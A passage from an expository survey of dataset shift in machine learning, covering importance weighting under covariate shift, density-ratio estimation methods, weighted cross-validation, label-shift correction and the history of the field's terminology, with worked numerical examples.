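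The worked example partly supports him. Under the table's approximation, the unweighted quadratic has a lower test error than the weighted line at every sample size, since 3σ²/n is less than 4σ²/n + 1/2880. Below about 180σ² examples, the unweighted line beats both. Someone who can choose between a line and a quadratic therefore has no reason to use the weights. But the quadratic is a correct model with only three parameters. In the same set-up, a correct polynomial with k parameters would add about kσ²/n to the test error, so for k above four, a weighted line could beat it if the error from fitting a line to a curve was small enough.

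Masashi Sugiyama, one of the volume's editors, responded to the objection that a sufficiently complex model makes weighting unnecessary. A model that is too complex has a large variance, so in practice people try several models and keep the one with the lowest estimated error. Some of the candidates will be misspecified, since the comparison is meant to rule such models out. Ordinary cross-validation tests a model on training examples held back from fitting, and for misspecified models it gives a biased estimate of the test error. Sugiyama concluded that importance weights are indispensable even when the goal is a correct model.

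Ordinary validation can select the wrong model, as the two straight lines show. On held-out training data, the unweighted line has an error of 16/2880 and the weighted line has an error of 121/2880, so ordinary validation would select the unweighted line. Weighting the same held-out data gives errors of 16/2880 and 1/2880, which reverses the choice. Like Zadrozny's argument, this one supports using weights in evaluation but not necessarily in fitting. It is also weaker for large samples, because if one candidate is correct and the sample is large, that candidate also has the lowest error on the training inputs and ordinary validation will find it.

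Arthur Gretton's experience was closer to Storkey's view, even though he had helped develop a method for estimating the weights. He and his colleagues found that weighting made little difference when they had plenty of data and cross-validated carefully, and that it was not always better than unweighted training. He saw larger gains from weighting when researchers deliberately used a simpler model than cross-validation would suggest. They may want a model they can interpret, or they may have few examples with many inputs, which is why linear classifiers are popular in brain imaging.

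Shimodaira agreed that a correct model removes the problem, but thought such models were hard to find. He later studied how species are related by descent, where DNA data were accumulating faster than models of evolution were improving. He wrote that those models were always considerably misspecified relative to the amount of data. Practitioners kept using them because they wanted parameters they could interpret.

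Shai Ben-David raised a different difficulty with relying on a rich model. If the possible inputs far outnumber the examples, hardly any input will occur in both the training and test data. The same p(y|x) could then give every training input the label 1 and every test input the label 0, and no method could learn the test labels from such training data. The covariate shift assumption is therefore useful only together with some restriction on the possible labeling rules, such as that a straight line fits them well, and a model family rich enough to contain any rule provides no such restriction.

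### Proofs for finite samples

Shimodaira's theorem left open whether some method other than weighted likelihood could beat the unweighted fit when the model is correct, and whether the unweighted fit does well in samples of limited size. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, answered both questions for models with a fixed number of parameters. They proved that the excess test risk of ordinary maximum likelihood is, up to constant and logarithmic factors, at most

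tr(I_test I_train⁻¹)/n

I_train and I_test are Fisher information matrices. I_train measures how precisely the training inputs determine the parameters, and I_test measures how much errors in the parameters matter on the test inputs. Ge and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the same form for every method, so in general no algorithm can improve on the unweighted fit by more than such factors, even when given the exact test distribution.

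For a linear regression with d independent inputs, each with a standard deviation of 1, the trace equals d plus the squared distance between the training and test means. With ten inputs and a distance of 3, it rises from 10 to 19, so the same accuracy takes about 1.9 times as many examples. Covariate shift thus increases the number of examples needed even when the model is correct, and weighting cannot reduce that increase. The importance weights in this case have no upper limit, which doesn't prevent the unweighted fit from working but violates a condition of the corresponding guarantee for weighted likelihood.

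Ge and colleagues confirmed that when the model is misspecified, ordinary maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer where the weighted version converges to the right one. They also showed that the weighted version is the best possible, but only for certain cases constructed for the purpose.

They consider the correct-model case increasingly relevant because large modern models can represent almost any relation, but their theorems do not establish this. The bound holds only above a minimum sample size. For logistic regression, they put this minimum at no less than the fourth power of the number of parameters, or a trillion examples for 1,000 parameters, though they acknowledge that it may be higher than necessary. Large neural networks have far more parameters, so applying the result to them requires separate evidence.

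Ma, Pathak and Wainwright (2022) studied more flexible models in *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression*. Kernel ridge regression fits a function from a very large space to the data, with a penalty λ‖f‖² that favours smooth functions. They proved that the unweighted method is within logarithmic factors of the best achievable error if the true function lies in that space and no importance weight exceeds a bound B. The method requires B but not the individual weights.

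The penalty has to change with the shift. It pulls the fitted function away from the truth, and the average squared error can be up to B times as large on the test inputs as on the training inputs. Ma and colleagues bound the error caused by the penalty by a term proportional to λB, so as B grows, the best λ gets smaller and the fit becomes less smooth.

A correct model does not make every unweighted method optimal under covariate shift. Instead of adding a penalty, as kernel ridge regression does, one can minimise the squared error among all functions whose norm ‖f‖ is no greater than that of the true function. Without covariate shift, this works as well as kernel ridge regression. Ma and colleagues constructed cases of covariate shift in which it does strictly worse, even though the permitted functions include the true one. The method selects the permitted function that best fits the training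 data, and that function can be far from the truth at the test inputs.

When the weights have no upper limit but their average square is finite, Ma and colleagues return to weighting, capping the largest weights before fitting. They prove that the resulting estimate is again within logarithmic factors of the best possible.

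## How are the weights estimated, and what do they cost?

An importance weight is a ratio of two densities, both usually unknown. Zadrozny arrived at such weights by studying selected samples, and in 2004 brought the econometricians' term "sample selection bias" into machine learning. Unlike Heckman, she concentrated on selection that depends on x alone. An economist who wants to know how each input affects the outcome has to keep variables that affect only selection out of the outcome equation, but someone who only wants accurate predictions can include them among the inputs. Zadrozny accepted that selection might still depend on y, but thought it more realistic to assume that selection depends on x alone than to assume a random sample.

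### Which learning methods need weights?

Zadrozny called a learning method local if, with unlimited data, its output depends only on p(y|x), and global if it also depends on p(x). Her local methods were logistic regression, Bayesian classifiers that estimate p(x|y) without simplifying it, and hard-margin support vector machines, which find the widest gap between two perfectly separable classes. Her global methods were decision trees, soft-margin support vector machines, which tolerate some misclassified examples, and naive Bayes, which treats the inputs as independent within each class.

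Zadrozny tested four of these methods on the Adult dataset, a standard set of US census records, using training samples in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to appear as older people. As the samples grew, logistic regression became as accurate as it was when trained on random samples. The gap did not shrink for the soft-margin machine, and naive Bayes got worse with more data. Decision trees did well even though she had classed them as global. She suggested this was because selection distorts a tree's choice of splits but not the label frequencies at its leaves.

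A year later Fan and colleagues, including Zadrozny, corrected the scheme, which had tacitly assumed that logistic regression can represent the true p(y|x) and that naive Bayes cannot. In the corrected version, a method can be local on one dataset and global on another, depending on whether its family of models is correct or misspecified in Shimodaira's sense. As an example, they generated data in which one of 20 yes-or-no inputs determined the probability of each label and a different input determined selection. Naive Bayes did as well on selected samples as on random ones.

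Fan and colleagues' evidence that selection can harm logistic regression is weaker. They took six pairs of newsgroup topics, trained on older posts and tested on newer ones, and compared the results with a random split. The error of logistic regression changed by at most half a percentage point, and in four of the six pairs it was lower when training used the older posts. Decision trees were affected more. On posts about the Middle East and about guns, their error rose from 10.5% to 20.3%. Fan and colleagues attributed such changes to selection on x alone, because the proportion of old to new posts was the same for each topic, but p(y|x) can change even when the share of each label stays the same.

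### Estimating the ratio

A lender that keeps its rejected applicants' forms can train an ordinary classifier to predict s from x, then use the estimated P(s = 1 | x) to calculate the weights. Zadrozny recommended using these weights to draw a smaller, corrected sample. In the lending example, group A has a weight of 2/3 and group B a weight of 2, so the lender would keep all 100 loans from group B and a random third of the 300 from group A. Any learning method can use these 200 loans, even if it cannot handle weights.

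Zadrozny tested the weights on records of charity gifts, which averaged $15.62. She selected higher-income donors with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.3. Across 1,000 such selections, the unweighted average was consistently too high. The weighted averages centred on $15.62 but varied slightly more than the unweighted ones.

In other applications there is no record of who was left out, only a set of unlabelled inputs from the test population. One approach is to estimate p_train and p_test separately and take the ratio p_test/p_train. A kernel density estimate, for example, places a small bump on every observed input and adds the bumps together. Huang, Smola and colleagues, in *Correcting Sample Selection Bias by Unlabeled Data* (2007), warned that small errors in the estimate of p_train can produce very large weights. Density estimation also becomes much harder as the number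 of input variables grows. Three other methods therefore estimate the ratio directly. If the lender treats all 600 applicants as the test inputs, each can recover the weights 2/3 and 2.

**Kernel mean matching.** Huang and colleagues chose weights that make the average training input resemble the average test input. With n training inputs xᵢ and m test inputs x′ⱼ, the method solves

minimise ‖ (1/n) Σ βᵢ Φ(xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ Φ(x′ⱼ) ‖²

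subject to 0 ≤ βᵢ ≤ B and | (1/n) Σ βᵢ − 1 | ≤ ε

Here βᵢ is the weight of example i, and Φ converts an input into a list of features. If the only feature is the applicant's group, the weights must make each group half of the weighted sample. With a suitable kernel, Φ produces enough features that two distributions with the same average features must be identical. With unlimited data, the solution is then exactly the importance weight. The limit B prevents any one example from dominating, and ε allows the average weight to differ slightly from 1.

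Huang and colleagues ran 23 tests on deliberately biased samples from standard datasets. Kernel mean matching was the most accurate method in 13 of them, and in several it beat weights calculated from the true selection probabilities. This may be because estimated weights also correct for chance. Suppose a lender accepts each member of group B with probability one third and happens to accept 110 of the 300 instead of 100. Weighting each by 3, the inverse of the true probability, makes them stand for 330 people, while weights based on the actual count make them stand for 300. The gains were sometimes tiny, as on German credit data with 214 selected examples, where the error fell from 28.3% to 28.0%.

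**KLIEP.** The Kullback–Leibler Importance Estimation Procedure fits a formula for the weight at any input. Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Importance Estimation with Model Selection* (2007). The formula is a sum of Gaussian bumps centred on up to 100 of the test inputs:

ŵ(x) = Σ αₗ exp(−‖x − cₗ‖²/2σ²)

If ŵ is right, then ŵ(x) p_train(x) equals p_test(x). The Kullback–Leibler divergence between p_test and this product is a constant minus the average of log ŵ over the test distribution. Minimising the divergence therefore amounts to the following problem:

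maximise Σ log ŵ(x′ⱼ) over the test inputs

subject to Σ ŵ(xᵢ) = n over the training inputs, and every αₗ ≥ 0

The first constraint makes the estimated test density integrate to 1. With one free weight per group instead of Gaussian bumps, the lender would maximise 300 log w_A + 300 log w_B subject to 300 w_A + 100 w_B = 400. The maximum is at w_A = 2/3 and w_B = 2.

**A classifier.** The third method pools the training and test inputs and trains a classifier to tell which set each came from. By Bayes' rule,

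w(x) = [P(train)/P(test)] × [P(test | x)/P(train | x)]

The lender's pool has 400 training inputs and 600 test inputs. Group A appears 300 times in each set, so its weight is (400/600) × 1 = 2/3. Group B appears 100 times in the training set and 300 times in the test set, so its weight is (400/600) × 3 = 2. Bickel, Brückner and Scheffer (2009), in *Discriminative Learning Under Covariate Shift*, developed this approach from a 2007 conference paper. They also fitted the weights and the final classifier together in one optimisation, but fitting them separately, in two steps, worked about as well in most of their tests.

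### How the estimators compare

Sugiyama, Nakajima and colleagues compared the methods on nine standard datasets, with 100 training examples and 500 test inputs each time. The table gives each method's average test error relative to an unweighted model's. They reported results for three kernel widths in kernel mean matching, which has no built-in way to choose the width.

| Source of the weights | Average test error (no weights = 1) |
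|---|---|
| Separate kernel density estimates | 1.07 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 0.3 | 0.98 |
| Kernel mean matching, width 1 | 1.20 |
| KLIEP | 0.94 |
| Classifier (logistic regression) | 1.06 |

KLIEP did best in a comparison run by its inventors, but its average gain was only 6%, while each method's error typically varied by more than 30% from run to run. Half of the weighting schemes in the table did worse than using no weights.

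The classifier did better in Bickel and colleagues' tests. One used 1,000 training emails from various sources to build spam filters for nine people's inboxes. Without weights, the filter ranked a random legitimate email above a random spam email about 0.6% of the time. The classifier's weights, estimated with roughly 1,000 unlabelled emails from the user's inbox, cut this ranking error by 30% on average. Kernel mean matching did similarly well, but separate density estimates did not beat the unweighted filter. A second test sorted computer science papers by topic, with training papers from before 1996 and test papers from after it. The classifier's weights cut the ranking error by up to 15%, while kernel mean matching did far worse than no weights. In a third test, on radar data from minefields, kernel mean matching was among the best methods.

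### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Cross-validation needs the same correction as training. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply the loss on each held-out example by its importance weight. If the procedure holds out one example at a time, the score is

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) l(f₋ᵢ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where f₋ᵢ is the model fitted without example i. Since that example had no part in fitting f₋ᵢ, the weighting identity applies to it as it would to any new case. The expected score is therefore exactly the expected test risk of a model trained on n − 1 examples. The proof holds for any model and any loss function, including the 0–1 loss, whereas Shimodaira's criterion requires a likelihood.

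In one experiment, they fitted a straight line to a wavy curve, using 150 noisy examples. The training inputs were normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the test inputs were normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.25. They used cross-validation to choose the exponent a in Shimodaira's flattened weight w(x)^a from eleven values between 0 and 1. Over 1,000 runs, the average test error was 0.356 with ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 with weighted cross-validation. Choosing the best exponent in hindsight would have given 0.069.

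The gain was smaller on real data. The same researchers used 14 sets of brain recordings from five people. A classifier had to tell two kinds of signal apart, and the signals had drifted between sessions. With the exponent chosen by weighted cross-validation, the weighted classifier had a lower error than the unweighted one in five sets, a higher error in one and the same error in eight. Even with the best exponent in hindsight, weighting lowered the error in only eight of the 14 sets.

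Weighted cross-validation cannot be used to choose between different estimates of the weights, because its score depends on those weights. KLIEP estimates can instead be compared by how large log ŵ is on held-out test inputs, which requires no labels. A classifier that separates training from test inputs can also be checked on held-out inputs. Kernel mean matching gives weights only for the training inputs it was fitted to, so neither check is directly available.

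### The cost in precision

Even exact weights make estimates less precise, because a few heavily weighted examples can determine the result. Cortes, Mansour and Mohri analysed this cost in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting* (2010). Over the training distribution, the weights have an average of 1 and a variance of E[w²] − 1. For a single model chosen in advance, with losses between 0 and 1 and no weight larger than M, they proved that with probability at least 1 − δ

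R_test(f) ≤ R̂_w(f) + 2M log(1/δ)/(3n) + √(2 E[w²] log(1/δ)/n)

R̂_w(f) is the weighted average loss on n training examples. The last term matters most for large n, and if E[w²] doubles, keeping that term constant takes twice as many examples. Cortes and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the error. Under certain conditions, the weighted estimate has a small but fixed probability of being wrong by at least √((E[w²] − 1)/(4n)) for some model in the family.

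The effective sample size expresses the same cost as a number of examples. Suppose the losses have variance σ² whatever the weight. The variance of their weighted average is then

σ² Σ wᵢ² / (Σ wᵢ)² ≈ σ² E[w²]/n

An unweighted average of k examples has variance σ²/k, so a weighted average of n examples is about as precise as an unweighted average of n/E[w²] examples. For the lender, E[w²] = ¾ × (2/3)² + ¼ × 2² = 4/3, so its 400 weighted loans give about the same precision as 300 unweighted ones.

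The cost rises quickly when many inputs shift at once. Suppose the training inputs are d independent normal variables with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and at test every mean is 0.5. Writing μ for the vector of these shifts, the weight is exp(μ·x − ‖μ‖²/2), and

E[w²] = E[exp(2μ·x)] exp(−‖μ‖²) = exp(2‖μ‖²) exp(−‖μ‖²) = exp(‖μ‖²) = exp(0.25d)

The last column of the table shows how often the best possible classifier could tell training inputs from test inputs, given equal numbers of each.

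| Number of inputs, d | E[w²] | Effective size of 10,000 examples | Accuracy at telling training from test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.28 | 7,788 | 60% |
| 10 | 12.2 | 821 | 79% |
| 20 | 148 | 67 | 87% |
| 40 | 22,026 | 0.45 | 94% |

Each of the 40 inputs has shifted only a little, but together these shifts leave hardly any overlap between the two populations. An effective size below 1 means that the average of w² depends on examples so rare that a sample of 10,000 will usually contain none of them. The weights in an actual sample then vary less than they should, and the weighted average is unreliable. So if a classifier separates training from test inputs very accurately, the weights computed from it may be unreliable.

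An unweighted model can avoid most of this inefficiency if it is correctly specified. By Ge and colleagues' formula, a correctly specified linear regression on these 40 inputs needs only about a quarter more examples than it would without the shift. Weighting on all the inputs is also inefficient when few of them affect the label. If the label depends on only one input and the model uses only that input, weighting by that input's density ratio is enough, and E[w²] falls from 22,026 to 1.28. This requires knowing which input the label depends on.

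A change in spread can be worse than a change in the mean. If the training and test inputs are both normal, E[w²] is finite only when the training standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the test one. Cortes and colleagues give the example of training inputs with standard deviation 1 and test inputs with the same mean and standard deviation 10. The few training inputs far from the mean get very large weights, and the largest weight grows almost in proportion to the sample size. In a two-dimensional classification experiment, weighted training learned the task fairly quickly when the training spread was 0.75 times the test spread, but when it was 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% with 5,000 examples.

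Practitioners often cap the largest weights, which reduces the variance but introduces bias. When Cortes and colleagues capped the top 1% of weights in the easier version of their experiment, the results got worse, because those weights were correct and the examples mattered. They had more success grouping the weights by size and replacing each with the average of its group. This can range from giving every example the same weight, with a single group, to leaving the weights unchanged, with one example per group. They chose the number of groups by cross-validation, and the error fell faster as the training set grew than it did with the original weights.

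### When part of the test population is missing

Without overlap, weighting cannot recover the test risk at any sample size. With only slight overlap, the estimate is imprecise, which shows up as a small effective sample size. Suppose the lender accepts three people from group B and all 300 from group A. Group B's weight is then 50.5 and group A's is 0.505, and the 303 loans have an effective sample size of about 12. The estimate of the overall repayment rate could range from 45% to 95%, depending on how many of the three group B borrowers repay.

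If the lender accepts nobody from group B, the effective sample size no longer reveals the problem. All the loans have the same weight, so it is 300, the full number of loans. The weighted repayment rate, after dividing by the sum of the weights, is 90%, but the true rate is 75%. The average weight can still reveal the problem. Group A makes up half of the applicants and all of the sample, so its true weight is 1/2. The average weight is therefore 1/2 below 1, and this gap is the share of applicants with no counterpart among the loans. Forcing the weights to average 1, as KLIEP does, hides the gap.

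Liu and Ziebart (2014), in *Robust Classification Under Sample Selection Bias*, proposed minimizing the worst-case loss instead of reweighting. Their method uses the training data to estimate certain statistics of the inputs and labels. It then picks the classifier whose greatest possible loss on the test population, over every p(y|x) consistent with those statistics, is smallest. If nothing links group B to group A, the safest prediction for a member of group B under logarithmic loss is a 50% chance of repayment. This prediction reflects the lack of information about group B, whereas reweighting would extend group A's record to everyone. Better predictions for group B require an explicit assumption about how the groups are related, which the framework allows.

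### Ratios without an upper limit

Many guarantees for estimated weights assume that the true weights have an upper limit, which fails even for two normal distributions with different means. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, get round this by first comparing the test inputs with a mixture of training and test inputs. If a share α of the mixture comes from the test population, the relative ratio is

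r(x) = w(x) / (α w(x) + 1 − α)

The ratio r never exceeds 1/α, however large w(x) is. The method estimates r, caps the estimate just below 1/α, and converts it back to a weight with w = (1 − α) r/(1 − α r).

The cap is necessary because the conversion magnifies errors. With α = 1/2, a relative ratio r of 1.98 corresponds to a weight of 99 and one of 1.99 to a weight of 199, so an error of half a percent in r doubles the weight. Liu and colleagues let the cap rise with the number of unlabelled inputs. They prove that the estimated weights approach the true ones if r is smooth enough and the average of w raised to some power greater than four is finite.

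They then use the estimated weights in kernel regression. When all the powers of w have finite averages, the regression error falls at almost the best possible rate, provided there are many more unlabelled inputs than labelled examples. In the least smooth case they allow, the number of unlabelled inputs has to grow as the square of the number of labelled ones, so ten times as many labels require a hundred times as many unlabelled inputs. The paper contains no experiments, so it does not show how well the method works with samples of ordinary size. More unlabelled inputs also cannot prevent the weights themselves from reducing the effective sample size. In the Gaussian example with 40 inputs, which meets the condition on the powers of w, even the exact weights leave 10,000 labelled examples with an effective size below 1.

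## How did "dataset shift" become a named problem?

By 2006 several groups could estimate importance weights, but they had no agreed name for the problem the weights were meant to solve. At NIPS, a machine learning conference, Huang and colleagues that year used "sample selection bias" for any case in which training and test data come from different distributions. Sugiyama and Storkey called the same situation "covariate shift" in *Mixture Regression for Covariate Shift* (2006). Both terms had originally been narrower, since Heckman had studied selection on the outcome and Shimodaira had studied a change in the inputs alone. Credit scoring researchers used "reject inference" for learning from accepted applicants only, and others wrote about "population drift" or "concept drift".

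### From a workshop to a book

In *Learning when test and training inputs have different distributions*, Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues announced a workshop for 9 December 2006, after the main NIPS conference. They described covariate shift without using the term. Their example was a designed experiment, in which the researcher may choose training inputs very unlike those the model will later receive. They wanted to find out when it helps to account for this difference explicitly.

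Hal Daumé III, who attended the workshop, worked on language processing and knew the problem as domain adaptation. In his blog post *learning when test and train inputs* (2007), he wrote that both p(x) and p(y|x) changed in the problems he met, though he hoped not by too much. He thought the theory was advancing, but almost none of the practical results convinced him, because most came from unrealistic datasets even though suitable real data existed. He also recalled that an economist had won a Nobel prize for partly solving an insurer's version of the problem, in which claims data exist only for people who were given policies. Daumé believed this work was called "covariate shift", confusing Heckman's problem with Shimodaira's. He had also forgotten the economist's name, and a reader supplied it, James Heckman.

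In the volume edited by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Shimodaira recalled a talk Sugiyama gave in Tokyo, after which Shun-ichi Amari, a pioneer of neural network theory, asked why the problem was called covariate shift. Shimodaira, who was in the audience, answered that he had come up with the term for the title of his 2000 paper. He realized from the question that the title had not conveyed its context. By then he had moved on to other research, partly because he had no good application for the theory.

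The four organisers conceived the 2009 volume during the workshop, which most of its contributors had attended. Storkey's recorded talk *When Training and Test Distributions are Different* (2007) became the opening chapter under almost the same title. Moreno-Torres and colleagues credit the book with the first use of "dataset shift". Its part on algorithms was devoted to covariate shift, so the new name was much broader than most of the methods published under it.

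### Storkey's six types

Storkey classified shifts by how the data came about. For each type he drew a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and darkened the variable whose distribution may change.

| Type | Causal diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple covariate shift | x causes y, and p(x) changes | A smoking ban changes people's habits but not the cancer risk of a given habit |
| Prior probability shift (label shift) | y causes x, and p(y) changes | The share of spam in the mail changes but its typical wording does not |
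| Sample selection bias | x causes y, and both affect whether a case enters the training data | More fast drivers than slow ones pass a speed detector on a motorway |
| Imbalanced data | y alone affects whether a case enters the training data, at rates the designer chooses | A lender discards most repaid loans so that defaults make up half the training data |
| Domain shift | A hidden x₀ causes y and also produces the recorded x, by a rule that changes | A camera moves from a well-lit place to a dark one |
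| Source component shift | A hidden source affects both x and y, and the mix of sources changes | A retailer starts to buy more of a product from one of its factories |

Selection on the outcome also explains regression to the mean. Suppose a health ministry tries a new measure in the districts with the highest illness rates. Rates there will tend to fall the next year even if the measure does nothing, because they were high partly by chance.

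Imbalanced data are easier to handle, because the designer knows the selection rates and can reverse their effect on the predictions. Storkey noticed that practitioners often skip this step, sometimes because the results look better without it. A lender that discards some of its repaid loans and skips the correction will predict too many defaults. That may suit the lender if a missed default costs more than a wrongly refused loan, but the relative weight it gives the two errors then depends on how many repaid loans it happened to discard.

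Correcting a domain shift requires estimating how the recording rule has changed. If prices and incomes have doubled since a lender collected its data, an applicant's income of 40,000 now means what 20,000 meant then. Storkey suggested estimating such changes from the distribution of the inputs, as photo-editing software does when it adjusts one picture's brightness curve until its pixels match another's. This works only if the two scenes, or the two groups of applicants, are similar. If the new applicants really are twice as rich, matching the two income distributions would erase that difference.

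Storkey thought source component shift might be the most common type. Suppose 2% of the items from factory A and 10% of those from factory B are faulty, and nothing recorded about an item shows where it was made. If half the retailer's stock comes from each factory, the fault rate is 6%. If the retailer later buys 90% from factory B, the rate rises to 9.2%, although neither factory has changed. Recording the factory would turn this into a covariate shift, as recording the applicants' group did for the lender. Storkey noted that the more easily the inputs reveal the source, the less it matters to model the shift.

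### When the label causes the inputs

When lung cancer is predicted from smoking, the input x helps cause the label y, whereas in spam filtering y causes x, because the sender's purpose determines the email's wording. While nothing changes, a model of p(y|x) can do equally well in both cases, because the joint distribution equals p(y|x) p(x) whichever variable is the cause. A change in smoking habits leaves p(y|x) as it was, but a change in the share of spam alters it. Storkey therefore warned that a model of p(y|x) may perform well without a shift and still fail once something changes.

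If the new share of each label is known, the correction is simple. Bayes' rule gives p(x|y) = p(y|x) p(x)/p(y) in both training and test. Under label shift the two versions of p(x|y) are equal, so

p_test(y|x) = p_train(y|x) × [p_test(y)/p_train(y)] × [p_train(x)/p_test(x)]

The last factor is the same for every label, so we can leave it out, multiply each predicted probability by the ratio of that label's new share to its old share, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

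Suppose a filter learned from mail that was 50% spam, and it gives a message a 0.90 probability of being spam. The share of spam then falls to 20%. The ratio is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for spam and 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for legitimate mail, so the corrected probability is

(0.4 × 0.90) / (0.4 × 0.90 + 1.6 × 0.10) = 0.36/0.52 = 0.69

The message contains the same evidence as before, but spam is now rarer. A filter that blocks messages that are more likely spam than not should block only those with an uncorrected spam probability above 0.8, where the weighted probabilities of spam and legitimate mail are equal (0.4 × 0.8 = 1.6 × 0.2). Without the correction, it would also block messages between 0.5 and 0.8, most of which are now legitimate.

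All this depends on p(x|y) staying fixed. If spammers reword their messages to get past the filter, p(x|y) changes and the formula no longer applies.

### Estimating the new shares without labels

The new share of spam is usually unknown, but unlabelled mail contains information about it. Suppose that, on labelled messages held back from training, the filter flags 90% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail. Label shift does not alter these rates, because they depend only on the wording of each kind of mail. If the filter flags 26% of the new messages and π is the new share of spam, then

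0.26 = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π)

which gives π = 0.2. Simply counting the flagged messages would have put the share at 26%.

With more than two labels, there is one such equation for each label the classifier can predict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) writes them together as p(D) = C p(Y), where p(D) contains the share of each decision the classifier makes, p(Y) contains the share of each true label, and the confusion matrix C contains the probability of each decision for each true label. The equations have a single solution if C is invertible, the condition given in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020). A filter that flagged spam and legitimate mail at the same rate would fail this condition, and the share of spam could not be estimated from its decisions.

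Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proved that the estimate approaches the true shares as the data grow, even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, as long as its confusion matrix is invertible. However, a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise. In the example, solving for π means dividing by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so with 1,000 new messages the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. If the filter instead flagged 60% of spam and 40% of legitimate mail, the divisor would be 0.2 and the standard error would be nearly 8 points, even if the flagging rates were known exactly.

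A second method uses the predicted probabilities themselves. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, published it in 2002 as an application of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm, a general technique for fitting models when some of the data are missing. It has two steps:

1. Correct every prediction on the new data, using the current guess at the share of each label. The first guess is the share in training.
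2. Average the corrected predictions to get a new guess, and return to step 1 until the guesses stop changing.

Suppose the filter gives each flagged message a spam probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.1. The guess starts at 50%, and the first round replaces it with the average prediction, 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.1, or 30.8%. Further rounds give 24.3%, 21.9% and 20.8%, and the guesses settle at 20%. No round makes the observed messages less probable under the model.

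Saerens and colleagues tried both methods on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on 50 cases from each of two classes, then tested them on data in which one class made up 20% of the cases.

| | Diabetes | Breast cancer | Liver disorders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share estimated by EM (true share 20%) | 24.8% | 18.0% | 24.6% |
| Share estimated by confusion matrix | 31.3% | 26.2% | 21.5% |
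| Accuracy without correction | 67.4% | 91.3% | 68.0% |
| Accuracy corrected by EM | 76.3% | 92.0% | 75.7% |
| Accuracy corrected by confusion matrix | 74.4% | 92.1% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy corrected with the true share | 78.3% | 92.6% | 79.1% |

Even a rough estimate of the share produced most of the available gain. The gains were much larger than importance weights usually gave under covariate shift, but the test was favourable because the researchers created the shift by leaving out cases of one class, which guaranteed that p(x|y) stayed the same. On artificial data where the shares had not changed, correction lowered accuracy slightly, from 87.0% to 86.9% with EM. The researchers therefore recommended a statistical test for a change in the shares before any correction.

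The EM method needs well-calibrated predictions, meaning that about 90% of the messages given a 0.9 probability of being spam are spam. Modern neural networks are often overconfident. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) reports that earlier comparisons had found EM the most accurate method once a separate step had calibrated the network. The paper's new method first counts the labels of the most confident predictions. It then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, corrects each prediction using the label shares counted so far, and adds the most likely label to the count. Because it uses only the most likely label, it can tolerate some errors in the probabilities. It consistently outperformed EM on the standard image collections MNIST and CIFAR-10, but it requires a fairly accurate classifier.

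### The same problem in other fields

Other researchers had been studying changing data for years before the workshop, and the journal *Machine Learning* had published a special issue on context sensitivity and concept drift in 1998. Work on concept drift focused on data that arrive over time, such as a computer user's commands, which a security system monitors for signs of an intruder. The user's habits change, so the system has to keep learning what is normal. In this setting new labels often keep arriving, and a system can respond by dropping old examples or giving them less weight. Importance weighting for covariate shift, by contrast, was designed for the case with no new labels.

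In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand argued that simple methods usually perform almost as well as sophisticated ones. The remaining difference may be smaller than the uncertainty from things that standard comparisons of classifiers ignore, including population drift and selective samples. If next year's applicants differ from this year's, a half-point advantage on this year's data is a weak reason to choose one method over another. Several statisticians responded that methods for such problems existed. Hand agreed in *Rejoinder*, mentioning Heckman's models for selection and, for drift, Kalman filters, which track a quantity as it changes. But he complained that people seldom built these methods into the design of a classifier.

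In language processing, domain adaptation dealt with models trained on one kind of text and used on another, such as a program that learned to find names in sports reports and then had to find them in general news. *Domain Adaptations for Computer Vision Applications*, a 2012 survey, traces this work to papers from 2004 and 2006 and describes covariate shift as a related field with a longer history. Daumé had been experimenting with a simple approach that trains one model on all the text, with an added input that identifies which kind each example came from. He reported that there were better methods but that this was "not such a bad approach". It needs labelled examples of both kinds of text to learn how they differ.

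### Settling the terms

Definitions still conflicted after the 2009 volume, as Moreno-Torres and colleagues found when they collected those in use. Most researchers required p(y|x) to stay fixed under covariate shift, but a 2009 paper by David Cieslak and Nitesh Chawla, who also co-wrote the 2012 paper with Moreno-Torres, defined covariate shift as a change in p(y|x) caused by a hidden variable. Another paper gave two conflicting definitions.

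Moreno-Torres and colleagues proposed keeping "dataset shift" as the general term and classifying its types by the direction of causation. Covariate shift could occur only where x causes y, and prior probability shift only where y causes x. They added concept shift, which Storkey's list had left out. Where x causes y, it meant a change in p(y|x) with p(x) fixed, and where y causes x, a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed. They reclassified selection bias as a cause of shift rather than a type, alongside environments that vary over time or between places. They considered the problem currently impossible to solve if both factors of the joint distribution changed at once.

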